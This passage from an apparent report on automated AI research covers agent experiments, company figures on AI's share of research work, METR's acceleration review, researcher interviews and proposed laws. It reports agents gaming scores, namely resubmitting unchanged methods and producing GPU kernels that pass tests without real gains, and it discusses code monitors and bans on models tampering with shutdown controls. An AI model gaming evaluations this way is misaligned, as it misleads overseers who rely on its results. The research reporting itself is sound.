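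Cheating was rarer in the ten-failures project, where a monitor read the code before each attempt. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. They note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. In Weco's run the tendency to cheat fell. Srikanth and colleagues counted how often an agent's GPU kernels ran faster in a test but gave no matching benefit inside a real training program. The rate was 55 per cent of 38 cases for the starting agent and 32 per cent for the final, better one.

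A score can be misleading even when an agent hasn't cheated. Google researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that these probes closed about half of the gap in error between a simple design and the best possible one. The researchers first did a small run and worked out why results on new data lagged behind the score AlphaEvolve was optimising, before starting a larger run. A system working without people would have had to notice this discrepancy itself.

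Yang, quoted in a Der Spiegel (2026) article on self-improving AI, sees this as the main obstacle. Humans still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and an AI that can't tell whether its own result is good may stop after the first round. The agents in these projects kept going because people had given them a reliable way to judge their results.

Such a score is hardest to build for the problems that matter most to safety. Chen and colleagues expect some faults to appear only after an AI has worked for days, so agents couldn't try hundreds of fixes as they did here. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse outcome for work that is hard to check. Automated research might convince both people and agents despite containing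 a serious error, and a company would then train its next model in the false belief that it was safe.

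## Records from inside AI companies

The agents in those five projects worked on problems that people had prepared for them. At AI companies, similar agents now do much of the everyday research. Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed figures on this during 2026. Most of these figures show how much work AI does, which is easier to measure than whether that work produces better models sooner.

### How much of the work AI does

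By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tries to measure how closely people supervise the work, which these shares don't show. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, the company listed 378 kinds of task involved in building Claude, such as designing experiments and repairing failed training runs. Each month Anthropic rated how much of each task Claude did, using Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. AI "leads" a task if it takes a high-level request and does most of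 the work, and a person approves the result.

Claude led 1 per cent of the work in March 2026. The share rose to 3 per cent in April, 12 in May, 14 in June, 22 in July and 26 in August. By then, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work but had not fully automated any of it.

Claude also produced the ratings, so Anthropic checked them against ratings by its staff. The two matched exactly 59 per cent of the time and were within one level 97 per cent of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35 per cent of the time. Collaborating and leading are one level apart, so the true August figure could be well above or below 26 per cent. Rating errors are less likely to explain the steep rise, unless Claude began rating its own work more generously over those months.

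Epoch AI has rated typical practice at the largest AI companies, and calls the ratings best guesses. In these ratings, AI leads several components of research, including writing and reviewing code, generating training data and launching training runs. Choosing what to work on, deciding what to release and allocating compute are still at level 1, where AI helps people think and people decide.

OpenAI describes a similar division of work. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher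 by March 2028.

Longer tasks still need human attention. Fortune (2026) reported that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents between four and eight hours. Very little of the work that researchers handed to agents was high-level planning. This is weak evidence about how well the agents would plan, because researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves.

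Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that growth rate for researchers' use of the agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in mid-August. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes that the researchers had more compute as well as better agents, so the agents may not be the only cause.

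Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds at open-ended tasks, in which the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. The success rate was 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A separate Claude judges whether each session succeeded, and the rate can shift when people start asking for different things. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers, and in about two hours it found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days.

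### Eight times the code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Some of the code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes helped customers but did not speed up development of the next model by four years.

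In a July analysis (METR, 2026), Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how much more research would result from eight times as much code. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and he gave coding and other work equal weight. If each line of code is as useful as before, total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This result barely depends on how easily coding and other work substitute for each other. It is about 2.7 times with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and about 2.9 times with an elasticity of 2. It changes so little because researchers choose how much code to write. If other work were a strict bottleneck, they would want at most twice as much code, because spending all their time on other work would at most double it. Since they chose to write eight times as much, the extra code must be worth something to them.

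The argument's weak point is its assumption about quality. If Claude writes longer code for the same job, or if easier coding leads researchers to try ideas they would once have dismissed, the true gain is smaller. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the argument.

Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as coding has sped up. Claude now also reviews every proposed change, and a retrospective test suggested that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Staff are producing far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so problem selection, or deciding which of them get time and compute, has become more valuable.

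### Staff estimates of their own uplift

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic called the figure plausible but expected the true increase to be somewhat lower.

Self-reported uplift has risen quickly. An online post by wunan quotes an earlier Anthropic survey of heavy users, which found a median uplift of 2 times and a mean of over 3 times. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that staff were informally reporting about 12 times by November 2026. These figures come from different groups of people, so they give only a rough trend.

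People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in codebases they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed that it had cut their time by 20 per cent. They therefore overestimated its effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their estimated fourfold uplift would be about 2.7-fold.

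That trial used tools that are now very old, so its 19 per cent slowdown is not evidence about current models. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that developers who returned from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Many developers had declined to submit tasks that they might have to complete without AI, which makes this kind of trial hard to run. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most, so the trial likely understated the gain.

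METR has since relied more on surveys. In results published in May (METR, 2026), respondents reported a median speed-up of 3 times, but estimated that the value of their work had changed by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. When asked the same question about different dates, they estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR suspects that even these estimates are too high. They are about half of what Anthropic's staff reported in the same month, though Anthropic's staff had a better model and answered a different question.

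METR (2026) also criticised the small sample, coarse answer options and framing of a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

The word "uplift" also has several meanings. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes them by what a company would accept in exchange for giving up AI:

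- **Serial labour acceleration of 4:** every employee gets four hours of working time for each hour that passes.
- **Parallel labour acceleration of 4:** the company has four times as many employees with similar skills.
- **Current work acceleration of 4:** last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

Serial acceleration is worth more than parallel acceleration because parallel research has limits. Current work acceleration can be high even when AI adds little value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build ten charts in an hour that would take a day by hand, but without AI would have made only the two that mattered. Greenblatt guessed that serial acceleration with Mythos Preview was about 1.55 times.

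### How much uplift would double the pace of progress

When it released Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about ten times the roughly fourfold uplift it had observed. Taken literally, that means a 40-fold uplift. Greenblatt thinks a serial acceleration of about 5x would be enough.

Greenblatt calculates the speed of algorithmic research as labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45, so a fourfold serial acceleration with the same experiment compute makes research about 2.1 times as fast. The calculation attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithmic research and the rest to bigger training runs, which AI labour doesn't speed up. Overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3, or about 1.8 times as fast. The table shows how much this result depends on the weight given to labour, which is 0.55 here. Greenblatt considers weights of 0.3 and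 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Weight on labour | Pace with 4-fold uplift | Pace with 40-fold uplift | Uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 9.2 | 3.7 |

Greenblatt trusts the formula only up to an uplift of about 30, so the 40-fold column is rough. But a 21-fold uplift is enough to double the pace even with the lowest weight on labour. Greenblatt acknowledges that Anthropic may have meant 40 on its survey's own scale, which could differ a lot from serial acceleration. Greenblatt says the figure is about 8 in the AI Futures Model.

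Under the same formula, progress can rise much less than output. In Kwa's calculation, eight times the code gives at most about 2.8 times the research labour. With Greenblatt's weights, this makes algorithmic research about 1.8 times as fast and overall progress 1.5 times as fast.

Both weights are open to dispute. In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. If algorithms accounted for 90 per cent of progress instead of two thirds, doubling the pace would take an uplift of only about 3.9. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which suggests a lower weight on labour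 and therefore a higher required uplift.

Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the required uplift grows over time. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress needs algorithmic research to go two to three times as fast. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so this takes an uplift of 4 to 9 at the start. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that the required uplift is very roughly 10 after several months of faster progress. This is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff report, but neither number is precise enough for the match to mean much.

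### Whether progress has sped up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence on the pace of progress. Two of its four authors, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, also worked on the growth models discussed earlier. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The data included benchmark scores for models Anthropic had not released.

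METR fitted trend lines to Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 points a year since then, which is 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). From this and other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

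The estimate depends on which models it includes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it was about 1.7 before METR added the newest unreleased models. If METR adds other companies' models, the estimate falls to 1.4. The lower figure may be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025 and has since caught up, but it may be too low if those competitors had tuned their earlier models to do well on these benchmarks.

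Public scores also suggest faster progress. On Epoch AI's index, the best model scored 122 in March 2023 (GPT-4) and 174 in November 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2). GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. Scores therefore rose by about 12 points a year before GPT-5 and 19 a year since, about 1.6 times as fast. This comparison uses only three models, and a single strong release at the end raises the ratio. Epoch AI also warns that some ways of preparing such data make more frequent releases look like faster progress, so it tests its conclusions on four versions of the data.

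All these indexes rely on tasks with clear answers. METR acknowledges that it may be overstating the acceleration, since progress on messier work could be slower.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this estimate because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

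Progress has also accelerated before without much help from AI. Anthropic notes that METR's time horizon used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. METR's faster trend begins in 2023, when Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's code.

The speed-up has come mainly from AI helping researchers. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR understands AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggest this could change soon. So far, the pace has roughly doubled with people still choosing the problems. If METR is right about the cause, automating most of the coding and much of the execution was enough to produce that gain.

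These gains could be a single jump or the start of a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. If the pace stays at its current level, 2027 will bring about two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. In the AI Futures Model, which includes such a loop, 2027 brings four to five years' worth. According to the newsletter Scheme, cited by Globaia, one unusually large training run could also have caused the jump, in which case the real speed-up might be only 1.2 to 1.5 times.

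Cotra's point about harder ideas helps tell these possibilities apart, because if the pace stayed doubled for several years, uplift would have to be growing. One year of data is not enough to show this. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further acceleration in the next 12 months, but its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the review.

The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. In August, even the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project gave a pace this fast less than a 4 per cent chance. On 10 November, the group put METR's estimate into its model, with AI alone speeding up progress about 1.7 times. All six forecasters now expect an AI in 2027 that can do all of a company's coding and match the taste of its best researchers.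 The result also bears on Greenblatt's dispute with Anthropic over the uplift needed to double the pace. If METR is right, the pace doubled while staff were reporting an uplift of about 12, so Anthropic's estimate of 40 was too high. But Greenblatt underestimated how soon the needed uplift would arrive.

### What the companies do not publish

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz notes that the redactions cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which would help show whether experiment compute or human judgement is likely to limit the next speed-up.

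In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of a risk report that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97. After comparing the two versions, METR concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

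The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Anthropic crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has.

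Compute figures are also sparse. Anthropic reported that safety work used 6 per cent of its research and development compute in one week of July, and 12 per cent of the compute used by AI doing research. It described this as a trial of the method, since one week can't show a trend. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion. If companies regularly reported how they divide compute between experiments, final training runs and inference for AI researchers, outsiders could estimate the weights in Greenblatt's formula instead of guessing them.

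OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update with the same main title as the September report, added the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to its figures on agent use, researchers' time, code and experiments. None of these measures, nor Anthropic's three, shows how often a chosen project went on to improve a model. A company could record whether a person or an AI proposed each project and whether its result was used in the next training run. After a year or two, those records would allow a direct comparison of human and AI problem selection, which no published test provides.

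## What AI researchers say in interviews

AI researchers are the best source on how they decide what to work on and which parts of their job they expect to keep. Company figures cover only how much of the work AI does. Several groups interviewed researchers between 2024 and September 2025, long enough ago to check some of the researchers' predictions.

### Eight researchers in 2024

Owen held one-hour interviews with eight researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024). Three worked, or had recently worked, at large industry laboratories, and the rest came from open-source projects, universities and a start-up.

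Six of the eight researchers stressed that planning is extremely important but described it as quick. One said that if the topic is uninteresting, the rest of the project will be too. Engineering and debugging took far more time. Some people gave estimates, though Owen did not measure anyone's hours. One thought an AI that could carry out well-specified experiments would take over 60 per cent of their time, and recalled spending at least a month coding variants of attention. Another guessed that debugging took 70 per cent of coding time, counting everything after the code first failed as debugging. A third expected such an AI to save only hours or days in a project lasting months.

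The third researcher also doubted that coding should be handed over at all, because writing unfamiliar code yourself makes you notice every decision, which helps later when the results look wrong. If that is right, coding and interpretation are hard to separate. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well with a separate Coder as it did alone, but Jaffe and Sherburn didn't run that comparison on people.

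All eight researchers expected automation over the next five years to centre on coding and debugging, with hypotheses and the analysis of results left mostly to people. Two thought agents would be able to turn a plain-language description into code and a finished experiment, which could automate half or more of their work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected a modest effect, and one called a 20 to 50 per cent improvement "pretty optimistic".

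These forecasts differ less than they seem to. A researcher who hands over a third of their hours to AI can produce 50 per cent more, and one who hands over half can produce at most twice as much. The interviewee who gave the 50 per cent ceiling also applied it only to AI as an assistant, and thought progress might speed up suddenly and substantially if AI replaced labour instead of complementing it.

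### How the forecasts turned out

The forecasts extended to 2029, but by late 2026 most already looked too cautious. According to Chan and colleagues, research staff at leading AI companies now delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems, and some delegate all their coding.

The 50 per cent ceiling has almost certainly been too low for Anthropic. If the AI Futures Project's estimate is right and AI alone has made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast, Greenblatt's formula implies an uplift of about 3.7. A 50 per cent gain is an uplift of only 1.5.

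The two optimists came closest. About two years into the five-year forecast, OpenAI announced its "research intern", which does much of what they described. Whether AI has automated half of the work depends on what counts as automated, since Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's work in August but at least collaborated on nearly all of it.

The four in the middle were right that AI would fully automate few tasks, since in August Anthropic rated none of its work as fully automated. They did not anticipate tasks where AI does most of the work and a person approves the result.

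The researchers were also right about the order, with coding first. But they expected AI to struggle with analysing results, and on TasteVal's small problems the best model now needs less than half as much compute as human experts. Their view that novelty would be an obstacle has held up better, as none of the submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an invented part. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can do research projects lasting months by mid-2028, about a year before the forecast period ends.

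### Twenty-five researchers in 2025

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at a leading AI company, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Seventeen described much the same path. AI first speeds up coding, then handles parts of a project under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles alone. Field and colleagues also asked what evidence would change their minds, and some of the milestones they named can now be checked:

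- **Tenfold uplift for AI researchers.** Anthropic's staff were informally reporting about 12-fold by November 2026, though people tend to overestimate their own gains.
- **An AI that trains a seven-billion-parameter model with very little human help.** Agents in PostTrainBench and RSI Arena have done the post-training part without people.
- **Tasks that take a person 40 hours.** One company researcher guessed that this was five doublings away, at four months each, which would mean spring 2027.
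- **Better judgement of research ideas, including in fields the model has not trained on.** On TASTE, most models still score near chance.
- **A new post-training method, proposed by AI and shown to work at a scale of 30 billion parameters.** TasteVal's experiments were far too small to test this.

AI has come closest to the milestones that involve carrying out research, as the interviewees would have expected. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between generating ideas and executing them, and they often expected generating ideas to be harder to automate. Many thought that AI lacked creativity. Two thought that generating ideas was easy but telling good ones from bad was hard. A PhD student pointed out that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, whereas models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

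The difference matters for a feedback loop. If AI lacks only the ability to pick good ideas, it can make up for that by testing many of them in experiments that take little time and compute, as in the weak-to-strong study. More testing won't help if AI can't come up with good ideas at all.

### Why they disagreed about an intelligence explosion

Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven named compute as a possible limit, and five named data. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs.

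Company researchers said they had watched progress from the inside and seen earlier objections proved wrong. Academics said that after decades of broken promises in AI, talking about an explosion could make someone look like a crackpot. Both groups have reasons to be biased. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which have investors to impress, while academics are rewarded for criticism.

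More data may not settle the argument. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants often talked past each other because they had different views of how automation works. The table lists four of these views and applies each to METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has about doubled.

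| Picture | How automation works | What the doubled pace would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does more and more of the research, and faster progress removes each obstacle in turn | The early part of a longer acceleration |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the research, but the results are too small to sustain further gains | A gain that will fade as ideas get harder to find |
| Amdahl's law | AI automates some tasks, and the others limit the whole | A one-time gain, mostly from faster coding |
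| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work from people | Fast progress that still depends on people |

Toner and colleagues give other examples of evidence that supports both sides. In 2025, models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, and people who expected fast progress could blame poor software that somebody would soon fix. The growing share of automated tasks could mean that the rest will follow sooner, or that AI has automated the tasks that are easiest to specify and check and the others will take much longer.

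Some evidence could still help distinguish between the pictures. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether people have to take on new, hard-to-automate kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones. Anthropic has already reported that code review became a bottleneck, which fits the expanding pie, but Claude now reviews code too. Epoch AI hopes to re-rate its list of research tasks as AI improves. If the list of tasks that need people kept shrinking while progress kept speeding up, both Amdahl's law and the expanding pie would become hard to defend.

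### What interviews can and cannot establish

Interviews are good evidence of how research is organised. Owen's participants described nested cycles, in which a bug in one experiment starts a small investigation with its own hypotheses and tests. Those who worked on small experiments barely mentioned the work of running them, but those who worked at large scale described it as a serious challenge, and one kept a big spreadsheet of when each training job was supposed to run. Another pointed out that research papers rarely describe this work, so AI models have less to learn it from. Tests that use a single GPU leave out most of this work.

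But researchers can't observe the strength of a feedback loop in their own work. In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that they expected progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with experiment compute as the main bottleneck. If that speedup is spread evenly over the 900-fold increase in labour, each doubling of labour speeds up progress by 7 to 36 per cent.

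They disagreed even more about experimental taste. Two thought that better-designed experiments would speed up the experimental part of a project by 10 to 15 per cent, while two others thought the experimental part would go at least twice as fast, and perhaps four or five times as fast. If the second pair is right, the case that research taste could drive self-improvement is much stronger. One of the five argued that noise in the data limits how good anyone can be at choosing experiments. Another thought that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, so better selection could help a lot.

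The results also depend on who agrees to take part. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 took part. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The views of the other 157 are unknown, so the share of all 182 who would agree could be anywhere from 11 to 97 per cent. Field and colleagues found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. They also looked for people who disagreed, but one PhD student doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem.

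The same problem affected METR's second trial of AI coding tools. METR (2026) reported that 30 to 50 per cent of developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore probably understated the effect of AI. Interviews about self-improvement probably overstate how seriously researchers take the idea, since those who take it seriously have more reason to accept an interview.

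Larger surveys have the same problem. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, but only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied. Its own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group, perhaps because they knew that developers in METR's first trial had overestimated their own gains. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers how much AI helps, who may be less biased than the people using it.

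### Red lines

Field and colleagues asked about red lines, limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. One example, from the statement of a 2024 meeting of scientists in Beijing, would forbid any AI system to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

The researchers were divided on thresholds, and even supporters saw problems. A precise threshold, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the danger it is meant to prevent. A broad one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure and might cover compiler optimisation, a routine way of making code run faster. One company researcher said that verification would be "a nightmare", and others thought that enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance.

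Interviewees also worried about timing. If a government sets a red line too early, it may block useful work over a capability that turns out to be harmless, and if it sets one too late, the line is useless. One former company researcher still saw an advantage in fixed rules, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule that everyone can read is harder to manipulate than a supervisor's judgement.

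Almost all interviewees favoured more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. They suggested mandatory reports on how far companies have automated AI research, more information about models used only inside companies, and continued human oversight. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, enforcing a red line would require much of this reporting, because outsiders couldn't otherwise tell when a company had crossed it.

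Participants in the Georgetown workshop also generally supported transparency but disagreed about whether to make it mandatory and what to publish. Some with government experience said that companies already shared information willingly in private. Strict legal duties might give company lawyers more say over what to disclose, so governments could learn less.

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, asked policymakers to go beyond transparency by considering limits on how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period and preparing ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. With a limit on pace, regulators would not have to decide in advance which single ability is too dangerous, but they would still need a trusted way to measure capabilities. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse such powers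 by slowing every company except one it favours.

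## Which ability a prohibition could target

Lawmakers could limit the pace of AI progress without naming a dangerous ability, but several bills in the US Congress name one or forbid a way of using AI. The largest AI companies have also included thresholds for automated research in their safety policies. Each bill or policy refers to an ability (what a model can do), an arrangement (AI improving AI without human direction) or an outcome (faster AI progress). One of these can occur without the others. For example, a model may have an ability that nobody uses for research, and METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has about doubled while people still direct the work.

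### The bills in Congress

In September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, gave CNBC a summary of a planned Human Control Over AI Act. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a ban on models that "recursively self-improve," rewrite their own goals, or tamper with their containment and shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity.

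This ban targets an arrangement, because it concerns what a model does on its own. Its scope depends on what "recursively self-improve" means. If the phrase means one AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on, the ban would forbid nothing that AI companies are known to do. If it is read in the broadest sense, the ban would stop Google from using AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, to speed up Gemini's training code. Weco AI's experiment is harder to classify, since one agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's scaffold while the underlying models stayed the same. A court would have to decide whether a scaffold is part of a model. Employees would want to know the answer in advance, because the bill includes criminal penalties for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system.

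Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar instead propose a ban that mostly names abilities. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who try to evade the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place.

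The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. The last comes closest to self-improvement, but it describes the feedback loop poorly. Any model that can edit code can edit the scaffold it runs in, so a literal reading covers today's coding agents. If the model must instead alter its own network, the ban covers almost nothing that companies do. A model can also design a better successor without modifying itself.

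The SAFE AI Act takes a third approach. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, make companies set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill in November and released the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it the first bill to deal directly with pacing and recursive self-improvement.

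The draft names an outcome and an arrangement, and leaves a regulator to set the numbers. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the proposal as a floor that states could build on.

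The draft also differs from rival proposals in when the checks happen. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. But a company's researchers use a new model before the public does, so a check at release comes too late to stop the model from helping to build the next one. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well.

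### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI won't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. In May, OpenAI (2026) called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

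The High level concerns how useful a model is, which OpenAI has to infer from tests and from its researchers' experience. These two kinds of evidence can conflict. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra fell short of the debugging score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High, but that same month OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern able to do some tasks that take a skilled researcher days.

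OpenAI's Critical threshold can be met by either an ability or an outcome, and the outcome is vaguely defined. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online post, says the framework doesn't define a generation of improvement or say how long "several months" is. It calculates that about three years of progress could build up before the outcome threshold is met. That is right if "several" means seven months, which at five times the usual pace would allow 35 months of progress, but three months would allow only 15. The post also points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside evaluator had checked.

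The post proposes that OpenAI should stop when a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, passes two months. This rule would target an ability that an outside organization already measures, rather than an outcome. If a model can complete 40-hour tasks half the time, its time horizon would need to double about three more times to reach two months, which would take 13 months at the recent pace. But time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks with clear answers, so the rule would largely limit coding ability.

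Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also uses an outcome but sets a lower bar, which is crossed when AI compresses two years of progress into one. Readers of an earlier version noticed that "progress" could mean AI capabilities as a whole or researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it means capabilities as a whole. The two readings differ greatly. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling researchers' productivity makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast, and doubling overall progress takes more than a fivefold increase in productivity.

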